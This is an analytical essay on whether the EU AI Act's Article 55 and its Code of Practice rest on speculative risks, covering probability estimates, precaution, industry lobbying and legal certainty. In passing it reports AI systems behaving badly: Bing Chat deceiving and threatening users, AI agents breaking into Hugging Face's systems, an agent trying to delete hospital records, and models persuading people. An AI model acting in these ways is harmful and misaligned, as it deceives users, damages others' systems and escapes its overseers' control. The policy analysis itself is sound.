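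Experiments show that AI models can manipulate people's views through persuasion, so that ability is no longer speculative, at least in text conversations with willing participants. Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold such conversations. The large-scale harm is still speculative in the first two senses, because the experiments do not show a model changing an election result and provide no sound way to estimate how often one would. The mechanism is also uncertain at one step, since a model that can persuade a volunteer may not be able to reach a voter who has little interest in the conversation.

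## Should legal duties wait until harm has been observed?

EU courts allow lawmakers to act before a harm has occurred but do not require them to, so whether they should is a policy question. The Center for Data Innovation wanted the duties to focus on "known and observed" risks but argued for this only briefly. The better arguments for waiting come from writers who do not oppose AI regulation in general.

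### Can anyone estimate the probability of a catastrophe?

Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate.

One way to estimate a risk is to use past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there is no comparable set of events for extinction caused by AI. Another way is to use a theory. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones occur. Nobody has a similar model of technological progress and how governments will respond to it.

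That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38 percent.

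Forecasters' good records on other questions do not show whose estimate of a rare event to trust. For example, one forecaster might always give the true probability of an event, while another does the same except that they never go below 1 percent. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to establish reliably that the first was better.

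Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a risk estimate with no method behind it is a poor one. They therefore place the burden of evidence on those who want restrictions. The estimates might also be too low, but they think that matters less as long as people use high estimates to argue for restrictions.

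This is a strong argument about extinction, but most of the harms covered by Article 55 are much smaller. Criminals have already locked hospitals out of their records, so a forecaster has past cases to start from when estimating the risk of a larger attack. A forecaster has no comparable cases for a model that nobody can shut down. The argument therefore counts most against confident claims about extreme loss of control and much less against claims about cyber offence.

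Narayanan and Kapoor do not reject all forecasts either. They think predicting what models will be able to do is more feasible, and they recommend studying how people perform at work with AI's help. The Code calls for similar evidence. It directs companies to estimate when a model will reach the next risk tier and suggests uplift studies.

The essay advises governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". A reader commented below it that policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high, since nobody can rule that out either. This seems right, because a critic cannot assume that an unknown probability is close to zero.

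Article 55 partly passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test. Protecting a model from theft is useful even if no catastrophe is coming, because the model is valuable, and incident reports help regulators understand ordinary failures. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is harder to justify if the risk is negligible.

### The risks and costs of precaution

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) criticises a strong version of the principle, under which a possible risk calls for regulation even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this version gives no guidance, because regulating and not regulating both create risks. For example, slow approval of medicines protects patients from unsafe drugs but keeps useful ones from other patients. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal.

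A model that can find flaws in hospital software can also help the hospital repair them, so a delay may leave the hospital exposed for longer. Testing can also be risky, as the two incidents of July 2026 showed, so a model with few safeguards needs to be tested in a secure environment.

The other problem is that money spent on uncertain harms is not available for likely ones. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, imagines a society that faces ten, twenty or a thousand potential catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious dangers, some of them 90 percent likely. If it pays whatever it takes to remove the first catastrophe, it may have nothing left for the dangers that are very likely. A company has a similar problem on a smaller scale. If its security engineers spend a month on a scenario about rogue models and no rogue model ever appears,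 the company has lost a month they could have spent on a flaw that criminals are already using.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. Resilience means spreading defences across society so that safety does not depend on controlling a few developers. A hospital that can quickly restore its records is better off after any cyberattack, so money spent on this ability is useful even if the feared AI attack never comes. But governments have been slow to fund resilience. In May 2026 the Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* warned that without such funding, governments might end up with emergency measures that cost more and work less well.

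A precaution can be worthwhile even if the danger never arrives, provided its cost is reasonable. Sunstein observed in 2003 that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980, although the average loss from the gamble is slightly smaller. They buy insurance for the same reason.

Sunstein also gives opponents of Article 55 less support than his best-known argument suggests. He accepts weaker forms of precaution and calls it a truism that regulators need not wait for decisive evidence. In the 2024 article, he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against catastrophes of unknown probability, including those from AI, where it would be imprudent to "wait and learn".

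### Why waiting can be imprudent

A government can wait for a small or reversible harm to happen and then correct the rules. But when a harm would kill many people the first time it occurred, waiting to observe it means accepting at least one disaster before acting. Waiting may also leave the government unprepared when it does act. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that if governments start building expertise only when the risks are unmistakable, the time for proportionate action will probably have passed.

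An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, makes a more formal version of this argument. It recommends the maximin rule for AI, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule does not use probabilities, so Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of forecasts does not apply to it.

But maximin can justify almost anything, since people can always imagine a worse catastrophe. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to realistic threats, and to cases where people care little about what they give up. Sunstein replies that people usually give up a great deal. Eliminating the worst cases for AI would mean losing large gains in health, safety and income.

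The record of such warnings is mixed, too. Governments acted too slowly on asbestos and tobacco. But Gardiner applied the rule to genetically modified crops and the theorist Jon Elster to nuclear power, and Sunstein now finds both examples "badly out of date". As in *Pfizer*, irreversible damage is a good reason to act earlier only if the threat is credible on other grounds.

### Evidence that nobody had to collect

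A regulator who waits for evidence also needs someone to look for it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the existing evidence is biased because companies decide what to disclose. For example, in February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, Bing Chat, that sometimes deceived and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but, according to the paper, never published a report on what had caused them.

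Companies may even have a reason to avoid finding out whether their products are dangerous. Lawyers commonly advise them not to write down dangers in their products, because an opponent could use the documents in court. If no law requires a company to investigate, it can save money by not doing so. Casper and colleagues also point out that scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and that the prediction prompted people to look for it.

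Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues concede that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these help produce the missing evidence.

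They list 15 such measures, including internal risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part, more than any of the six countries they compared it with. They expect the burden to be fairly light because several large developers had already promised to do much of this work.

Some of the researchers whom Casper and colleagues criticise have come close to agreeing with them. In 2024, 17 researchers, including Narayanan, wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues found the group's proposals too vague and complained that five members had not disclosed ties to industry. A year later, a larger group that again included Narayanan wrote in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora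 et al., 2025) that policy must also help to generate scientific evidence. This group suggested that where experts disagree about a risk, policymakers should explore how to get the evidence faster.

The argument from missing evidence was stronger in early 2025 than it is now. Researchers have since studied all four risks, and some of the best evidence came from work that no law required, including the laboratory trial with 153 novices and the persuasion experiments. When researchers find little sign of a risk, advocates of regulation have to count that as evidence too. A duty to investigate would be a poor way of learning about a risk if a reassuring result could never reduce the duties that follow.

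Outside researchers can usually test a model before release only if its developer lets them. The developer is also the first to know about an accident on its own computers. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion to both the AI Office and the public. The article argues that the Act may not fully guarantee such reports, partly because most of the agents involved ran on a model OpenAI never meant to release, and the Act's rules apply to models on the market.

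Critics can also object that requiring companies to provide evidence leads to further rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. This answer is reasonable, but it assumes that lawmakers will interpret the evidence correctly. A company's statement that it "cannot rule out" a danger, for example, may mean that its tests found something worrying, or only that the tests were poor.

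### A break-even calculation

Someone who cannot estimate a probability may still be able to work out how high it would have to be for a duty to pay for itself. Let *C* be the yearly cost of the duty, *L* the loss a disaster would cause, and *e* the fraction by which the duty cuts the chance of the disaster. If the yearly chance without the duty is *p*, the duty prevents an average loss of *e × p × L* a year. It is worth its cost if:

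p > C / (e × L)

The figures in this example are invented. A duty costs €50 million a year and cuts the chance of a disaster by a tenth, so *e* is 0.1. If the disaster would cause a €10 billion loss, the break-even probability is €50 million divided by €1 billion (a tenth of the loss), or 5 percent a year. For a €100 billion loss, it is 0.5 percent a year.

In the second result, the larger disaster costs as much as the duty does over 2,000 years. Because the duty prevents only one in ten such disasters, it breaks even if they would otherwise happen about once every 200 years.

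Sometimes this settles the matter without any agreement on the probability. If every credible estimate for the €100 billion disaster is above 0.5 percent, the duty is worth having, and if every estimate is well below that, it is not. The difficult case is when credible estimates lie on both sides. Say that one expert puts the yearly chance at 0.1 percent and another at 3 percent:

| If the true yearly chance is | Average loss prevented per year | Cost of the duty | Net result |
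|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €10 million | €50 million | €40 million lost |
| 3% | €300 million | €50 million | €250 million gained |

The possible gain is larger than the possible waste. A government would break even on average if it gave the higher estimate a weight of about 14 percent and the lower estimate the rest. It could therefore adopt the duty even if it thought the sceptical expert was probably right.

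Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the 14 percent has no better basis than the estimates themselves. They would add that the assumed size of the loss can easily determine the result. If someone claims that the disaster would cost €10 trillion, the break-even probability falls to 1 in 20,000 a year, and almost any feared disaster would meet that threshold. They compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell is reason enough to believe in God.

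The calculation is just as sensitive to *e*, which gets far less attention. If the duty cuts the chance of disaster by only a hundredth, the break-even probability for the €100 billion loss rises from 0.5 to 5 percent. People who think the Code produces mostly paperwork are in effect claiming that *e* is small, and they can make that objection without calling the harm speculative.

Waiting for a disaster would not settle the disagreement quickly. Ten years would pass without a disaster about 60 percent of the time if the yearly chance were 5 percent, and about 95 percent of the time if it were 0.5 percent. A decade without a disaster would therefore be unsurprising in either case. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

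In *Regulating Uncertainty*, a legal analysis of the Act, Carey (2025) calls the systemic risks of general-purpose AI models "speculative" and "diffuse" compared with those of finance, which are well documented from the 2008 crisis. But he notes that the technology's dangers have had little time to emerge, and he still considers regulation essential.

Tests of what a model can do are usually more informative than the absence of disasters, because a company can run them many times and before anyone has died. This is the main reason to treat a duty to investigate differently from a duty to withhold a model.

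### How much evidence each duty needs

A duty to test and report costs far less than a duty to hold back a model. In another invented example, testing and reporting cost €5 million a year and reduce the chance of a disaster by a fiftieth, because they occasionally reveal a problem that the company then fixes. Holding back the model costs society €2 billion a year in lost benefits and halves the chance of the disaster.

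| Duty | Yearly cost | Cut in the chance | Break-even, €10 billion loss | Break-even, €100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and report | €5 million | 1/50 | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Hold back the model | €2 billion | 1/2 | 40% | 4% |

With these figures, holding back the model requires a probability of harm 16 times as high as testing does, even though holding it back is much more effective. The ratio depends on the figures, but a costly restriction will generally need much better evidence than a test does.

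Sunstein suggested a scale of this kind in 2003. Weak evidence of harm might support only more research, stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence controls. Even the first step would be hard to take without putting some duty on developers. Governments could pay for the research themselves, as the Center for Data Innovation would presumably prefer, but their researchers would still need access to the models.

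A credible path to serious harm should be enough to justify a duty to investigate, provided testers can examine at least some of its steps. The harm need not have happened already, and no reliable estimate of its probability is needed. All four risks in the Code meet that standard, although the evidence is weaker for extreme loss of control than for cyber offence. If nothing suggests that the mechanism could work, even a cheap test is hard to justify, because companies could be asked to test an endless number of such scenarios.

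Holding back a model should require evidence about that particular model, not just general worries about where AI is heading. Its developer would need good reason to think that the model has the dangerous ability, that the available safeguards would not contain it, and that the resulting harm would be grave. The delay must also reduce the risk of that harm. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, keeping this one off the market prevents very little, and *e* is close to zero.

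Safeguards fall in between. Modest evidence can justify a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, because it costs little and inconveniences few people, but a filter that also blocks questions from ordinary chemistry students needs stronger evidence.

Article 55 roughly follows this order. Every provider in the class must test its models, while a signatory has to consider withholding a model only if the risk fails its acceptance criteria. But the article goes further than Casper and colleagues, who propose that developers report on their safeguards and document their security. Article 55 requires developers to reduce the risks and secure the model. The argument that rules produce evidence does not justify those two duties, so they have to be justified by what is already known about the risks.

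The objection is strongest where the Code would have a company hold back a model because the company expects the risk to become unacceptable soon. A forecast based on steadily improving test results might justify a short delay, particularly if the company can release the model once it has better safeguards, but a long delay based mainly on speculation about future abilities would be much harder to defend.

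It also matters whether a release can be undone. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw it when new evidence arrives, so it can often reasonably release the model and keep monitoring it. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, which is a reason to accept somewhat weaker evidence for delaying an open release. However, Narayanan and Kapoor use restrictions on open models as an example of a policy that needs a convincing public justification, because many people and companies would lose something useful. A test result for the specific model would justify a restriction much better than an estimate of the probability of doom.

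## Do the duties leave developers unsure what the law requires?

A company could agree that all four risks deserve investigation and still object that it cannot tell what the law requires. Kaplan made roughly this complaint when Meta refused to sign the Code, but he gave no examples. Microsoft and Google, which both later signed, were much more specific in papers they sent to German ministries while the experts were still drafting the Code.

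### What Microsoft and Google wanted changed

Neither paper names its author, but the German parliament's lobby register shows who submitted them. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* to the economics ministry on 8 April 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). Google's German subsidiary sent *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* to the finance ministry on 17 February, according to Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025).

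Google was commenting on the second draft and Microsoft on the third. By July 2025 the drafters had dealt with most of the smaller complaints but not the two largest:

| Complaint | Who made it | What the final text does |
|---|---|---|
| Performance indicators distract from safety work | Google | Drops them |
| Companies must write and release reports every six months | Google | Keeps six-monthly updates for the most capable models, with exceptions; the public gets a summary only where managing the risk requires one |
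| Commitments are long and overlap | Microsoft | Has ten safety commitments, down from at least twelve |
| Companies must assess a model's risks four weeks after notification, often before training ends | Microsoft | Requires a company-wide framework by then, and a report on the model by its release |
| The Code dictates how to monitor a model after release | Microsoft | Mostly lists examples, but companies must monitor their own products |
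| Companies must report near misses | Microsoft | Has no separate duty to report them, but still requires companies to take them into account |
| Harmful manipulation does not belong on the list of risks | Microsoft | Keeps it |
| Outside evaluation should be optional | Both | Normally requires it, with two exceptions |

Trade associations also softened somewhat. EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action*, a joint statement issued by ten associations before the final text, called the Code a potentially valuable source of legal certainty but warned that the latest draft risked creating uncertainty instead. The Business Software Alliance, one of the ten, later welcomed "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act", according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Bitkom, Germany's digital association, was also fairly positive. In *EU stellt hohe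 Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025), it saw a chance for more legal certainty, though it expected difficult risk assessments and a lot of bureaucracy.

CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies and had also signed the joint statement, was less satisfied. In *EU's Final GPAI Code Imposes Disproportionate Burden* (2025), it acknowledged that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures "for greater clarity" but still called the measures "overly prescriptive and disproportionate". It used the phrase "legal uncertainty" about the copyright chapter.

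This matters because prescriptive rules are usually clear. A company may resent having to hire outside testers, but it knows that it has to. Much of the industry criticism of the safety chapter was about requirements that companies understood but disliked.

### How safe is safe enough?

The safety chapter is much more exact about procedure than about how safe a model has to be. For example, a signatory must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and must keep its documentation for ten years after release.

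Three terms cause most of the difficulty. The glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of such models accept as best at a given time. "State of the art" goes beyond best practice. An "appropriate" measure is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether it is best practice, state of the art or something newer.

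So a developer that copies its most careful rival may have reached only best practice rather than the state of the art. If every large developer tests for biological risk with written questions, a laboratory trial like the one with novices in Boston is arguably the state of the art. Each developer probably would not have to run such a trial before each release, because the Code also says that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, but a company's lawyer could not promise that the AI Office would agree.

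"Acceptable" is even harder to interpret. A signatory must choose criteria for acceptable risk and then justify how using them "ensures" that the risk is acceptable. This is circular without an independent standard for what is acceptable, and neither the Act nor the Code provides one.

Lawmakers sometimes set numerical limits on risk. In aviation, the usual target is that a failure that could destroy an airliner should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers can work with this target because they know a great deal about how often parts fail. If the Code had set a similar limit for AI-assisted biological attacks, the requirement would have been clear, but developers would have had no way to show that they met it.

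Open terms are common in EU law. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires companies to protect personal data with "appropriate" measures that take account of the state of the art. Companies complain about that wording too, but years of decisions by regulators and courts have given them some idea of what it means. Article 55 has no comparable record yet.

### Does outside evaluation go beyond the Act?

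Microsoft's best legal argument is that Recital 114 of the Act lets providers choose internal or external testing as appropriate. CCIA Europe's *EU’s GPAI Code* (2024) adds that lawmakers explicitly rejected mandatory third-party assessment while negotiating the Act. If so, the Code's drafters brought back a requirement that lawmakers had rejected.

Microsoft also objected that there were few qualified evaluators and no agreed way to tell whether an outside test was valid. It proposed that the Code merely encourage outside evaluation, and only when a model poses additional risks compared with existing ones and the company lacks enough expertise of its own but can find qualified evaluators.

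The drafters accepted something close to two of these conditions, in the exceptions for "similarly safe" models and for companies that cannot find qualified people. But a company with excellent in-house testers still has to look for outsiders, and the drafters required outside evaluation, which Microsoft had wanted them only to encourage. Signatories may give evaluators access on their own premises or hardware, which partly addresses Google's fear that outsiders would see trade secrets.

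This exceeds the Act if the provider decides when outside testing is "appropriate", as CCIA's account of the negotiations suggests. If the word instead sets an objective standard, the Code may simply describe when a careful provider would use outside evaluators. Either way, the Code is voluntary, so a provider that prefers to test alone can refuse to sign and try to show that its own methods are adequate.

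The requirement itself is reasonably clear, but a provider cannot know whether the AI Office would accept good internal testing from a company that has not signed the Code. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, Dr Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy also found the role of external evaluation unclear, though he was discussing the third draft, not the final Code. His think tank thought big American companies had too much influence over the Code.

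### Risks that depend on the finished product

Microsoft also argued that a model developer cannot properly assess harmful manipulation, because it depends heavily on the product that uses the model. A chatbot that remembers a lonely user's secrets and sends a message every evening may influence someone far more than the same model in a spreadsheet. The Act already bans certain manipulative systems, and Microsoft wanted the Code to treat manipulation only as a factor to consider. The drafters refused, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists harmful manipulation among the four risks in the final text.

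The persuasion experiments give Microsoft some support, because the AI's advantage over coached debaters depended on the speed and length of its replies, which a product's maker can change. But the experiments measured the model's persuasive ability without testing every product someone might build on it. The model's developer can test it the same way, and is better placed than its customers to reduce a dangerous ability in the model.

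It is harder to determine how far a developer's duty extends into other companies' products. Under recital (b), the chapter concerns models, not systems, but signatories should still consider the software around a model and the computing power available to it, as far as they can reasonably foresee these. A developer that sells access to 10,000 companies cannot test every product, and "reasonably foreseeable" does not define exactly where it can stop, so some guesswork remains. It can test likely products, such as companion chatbots and campaign tools, and the Code requires it to explain its assumptions about use to the AI Office.

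Near misses cause a similar difficulty. If an agent tries to delete a hospital's records and a backup saves them, nobody has been harmed, but the developer has learned something important. Microsoft wanted reporting limited to confirmed incidents because it thought the scope of "near misses" was unclear and that they fell outside the Act.

Under the final text, companies report near misses to the AI Office indirectly. A company may have to update its report on a model after a near miss, and when it reports a serious incident, it must include relevant patterns, such as data on near misses. This seems a sensible compromise. The early alert that preceded the Hugging Face break-in is the sort of warning a company should have on record. But a developer that runs millions of agent tasks still has to decide which blocked or failed actions count as near misses.

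### Does signing the Code make a developer safer?

A company that signs the Code can follow every measure in it and still not be certain that it has complied with the Act. The European Commission states in the Code's objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". CCIA Europe complained that signatories remained at a disadvantage compared with non-signatories.

That is hard to accept on certainty, because a company that refuses the Code faces the same open questions about testing and acceptable risk, without starting from a text that the AI Office has already accepted. CCIA has a better case on cost. A signatory takes on many specific tasks, such as finding outside evaluators, and the AI Office can check whether it has done each one.

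The Code also includes an instruction to interpret it in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks. This adds little uncertainty, because EU courts already consider a law's purpose alongside the ordinary meaning of its words and their context. A company could follow the exact words and still fail to comply. For example, if it gives its testers the full 20 working days but an account so restricted that they can hardly test anything, then on a purposive reading it has not done a proper evaluation.

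Some of the uncertainty is plainly due to drafting. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to interpreting Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It finds that Measure 8.1, on defining those responsibilities, most needs clarification, and offers a detailed checklist. The measure already describes an arrangement that counts as compliance, and it does not depend on how likely a biological attack is. If it still needs a checklist more than a year later, the drafters could have been clearer.

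Signatories can at least raise questions in a taskforce run by the AI Office. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026 covered how to implement specific measures. The taskforce helps signatories more than non-signatories such as Meta.

### Were the rules ready in time?

On 30 June 2025, 33 European start-up founders and investors wrote that "companies cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form". They were right about the Code at the time, as it was two months late. Caroli and Uuk (2025) replied in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* on the day the Code appeared. Laura Caroli is a former policy adviser in the European Parliament, and Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which took part in the drafting.

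They pointed out that the duties come from Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, and that companies had known the text and the starting date since mid-2024. The Code only helps companies comply with them. Few developers make models with systemic risk, and many of those had already published safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched the industry's best practices. They argued that further delay would itself damage legal certainty and penalise companies that had prepared on time.

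This answers the demand for a long postponement well, but it answers the complaint about vagueness less convincingly, because a company can know the text of Article 55 for a year without knowing how much testing is enough. They also wrote before the Commission had published its guidelines on who the rules cover, which came out on 18 July, 15 days before the duties began to apply. That left very little time to organise compliance, although the AI Office could not impose fines for another year.

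The guidelines did settle some questions of scope. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*, they use two tests for a general-purpose model, a threshold of 10²³ FLOP and the ability to generate content such as text or images. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, training a text model with seven billion parameters on two trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, just below the threshold. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²³, well above it.

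But rules this easy to apply can be a poor match for the risk. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that training computation may quickly become a poor guide to risk, because developers can now build models that are very capable for their size by specialising them or by distilling them (training a small model on a larger one's output).

### Would a court find Article 55 too vague?

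Legal certainty, a general principle of EU law, requires rules to be clear and precise enough for people to know their rights and duties and to foresee the consequences of their actions. Courts apply the principle more strictly where a rule imposes costs or penalties, as Article 55 does.

Legal certainty allows lawmakers to leave some details open. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling products that French law reserved for pharmacies argued that the legal definition of a medicinal product was too vague. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that many laws are unavoidably somewhat vague, and held that a law can be foreseeable even if people need legal advice to understand it. It expected professionals to take particular care. EU courts have used the same reasoning when companies challenged fines for price-fixing.

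Article 55 would probably survive a challenge to its wording. Terms such as "adequate" and "state of the art" leave room for disagreement, but a developer can still work out what kind of conduct the law requires, because any company with the money to train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP can afford good lawyers and usually knows more about the model's dangers than the regulator does.

A particular fine would be easier to challenge. Suppose a company sends the AI Office its acceptance criteria, hears nothing for a year, and is then fined because the office considers the criteria too lax. The company could fairly argue that it couldn't have foreseen the fine. That argument would fail if the company had skipped testing altogether.

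Open standards also have advantages for companies. Meyers and colleagues argue that they can lower compliance costs, since each developer can use methods that suit its business, but that they require further guidance to reduce legal uncertainty. Amazon and Microsoft, which are members of their think tank, supported the project. Similarly, under Recital (f) of the Code, if a company can show that another method is at least as safe and more efficient, that method should count as an advance in the state of the art.

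### What is known about cost and delay

Legal uncertainty can cost a developer more than the paperwork does. In a hypothetical case, an extra safety study would cost a company €2 million and produce no useful information, but the company thinks skipping it would add one percentage point to its chance of a €300 million fine. The study would therefore lower its expected fines by €3 million, so the company pays for it. A clear rule that the study was unnecessary would have saved the company €2 million without reducing safety.

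There is little good evidence on how often the duties leave developers unsure what the law requires. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) held 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. They deliberately chose a mix of large companies, small companies and civil-society groups. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association supported it.

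Most interviewees supported the Act's aims. SAP, the German software company, preferred one European law to 27 national ones. But companies also described uncertainty and, in some cases, fear. The head of compliance at Tiplu, a medical software company, said the company did not know how it would eventually be audited or which work it could safely postpone. N26, an online bank, estimated that about 90 percent of one of the Act's assessments repeated what German banking rules already required. Interviewees described effects including longer development times and companies avoiding AI or high-risk products.

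Their accounts are believable, but most concern high-risk systems such as medical software and credit scoring. Two of their main problems were missing national authorities and overlap with the rules of their own industries. Neither applies much to Article 55, because the AI Office already supervises compliance and few older rules overlap with it. A study of this size can also identify only the kinds of problem that occur, not how common they are or what they cost on average.

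The remaining evidence is mostly assertion. The German industry federation BDI warned in *Risks to Europe’s Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the third draft was costly, threatened investment and gave inadequate guidance, but the federation's published summary contains no figures. Twelve associations similarly said the reporting duties were too heavy, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

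Kaplan predicted that the Code would hold back the most advanced models in Europe, but no one seems to have published a measurement of whether it has. One could compare when developers released their largest models in Europe and in the United States, before and after August 2025, though a longer European delay might be due to data-protection or competition law. Critics say some of the risks are plausible but unproven, and for now the same is true of the claim that Article 55 delays models.

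### Unproven risks or poor drafting?

Better drafting or more guidance would remove much of the uncertainty about what the law requires, because most of the specific disputes have little to do with unproven risks. Officials don't need to learn anything new about biological weapons to explain who should oversee risk in a company, which near misses matter, or when internal testing is enough.

By contrast, the state of the evidence matters a great deal in deciding how much testing is enough. A developer can test for cyber offence by counting how many steps of a simulated attack its model completes, but there is no agreed test for extreme loss of control. A developer therefore cannot know whether its methods for assessing that risk are good enough, and the AI Office cannot easily tell it. More precise legal wording would not help much until researchers have better methods.

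Developers are unsure how much risk is acceptable partly because the risks are hard to estimate and partly because lawmakers left that decision to the companies in the first instance. If a developer knew that its model would raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the risk would no longer be speculative in the sense of being impossible to estimate. The developer still could not look up whether the increase was acceptable. The AI Office could reduce this uncertainty by publishing examples of criteria that it has accepted or rejected, with confidential details removed.

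## Did the focus on catastrophe push aside harms already observed?

While the experts were still writing the Code, groups that wanted stronger rules for AI also called some of its risks speculative, often more bluntly than companies and industry-friendly think tanks did. They feared that developers would prepare for remote disasters and neglect people whom AI was already harming.

### Critics outside industry

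In December 2024 CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, told the drafters that the priorities in their first draft were "backwards". It saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added a significant marginal risk of cyberattacks or of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. It described loss of control as a subject of "much academic speculation" that was "still quite fuzzily conceptualised". The draft's main list of risks put discrimination last, even though researchers had found plenty of bias in existing models, and left out privacy and sexual-abuse imagery.

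CDT Europe agreed that the Code should weigh both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, but complained that the drafters had relied on severity alone where nobody knew the probability.

In *EU AI Act: Systemic Risks in the First CoP Draft Comments* (2024), the model-sharing platform Hugging Face wrote that loss of control had no clear definition or threat model, which comes close to saying that nobody had shown how it could happen. It thought unintended harm was more likely, because companies were putting immature models into important services on a huge scale. One of its examples was the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update to security software crashed millions of computers. AI-written code could cause a similar outage without anyone misusing a model or losing control of it.

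Hugging Face also suggested that the list took this form because several large developers already had safety policies on these topics, so the drafters could expect them to accept matching duties. That is plausible, but it does not show that the risks are imaginary. A developer may write a policy on biological weapons because it wants lenient regulation, or because its own researchers are worried.

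Some of these judgements look weaker now. In its *Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft* (2025), Hugging Face called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The break-in makes it difficult to argue that the risk has no plausible mechanism, though it does not make the extreme scenario likely. Hugging Face was right about cyber offence, which it had called by far the most concrete of the four risks.

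### More duties or fewer?

Like these critics, the Center for Data Innovation wanted companies to spend their limited resources on observed risks. Microsoft made a similar point about "finite risk management resources" in its *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. But industry mostly concluded that the Code should demand less, while CDT Europe wanted it to cover more.

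CDT Europe asked the drafters to add three harms to the list: AI-generated child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without the subject's consent, and invasions of privacy, including mass surveillance. It also wanted to broaden the entry on discrimination, which in the first draft covered only "large-scale illegal discrimination". It wanted to remove "illegal" because it is unclear how equality law applies to models, and "large-scale" because a company might otherwise overlook harm to a small minority.

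CDT Europe proposed that the drafters rank the risks from least to most speculative, or state that the order meant nothing. It did not ask them to remove weapons or loss of control from the list, so a signatory would have had more to assess under its version than under the draft.

The request to drop "large-scale" is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines a systemic risk partly by its ability to spread at scale. CDT Europe answered that these models already operate at scale because so many products use them. That is a good reason to expect some biases to spread widely, but a company would still have to check whether a particular bias did.

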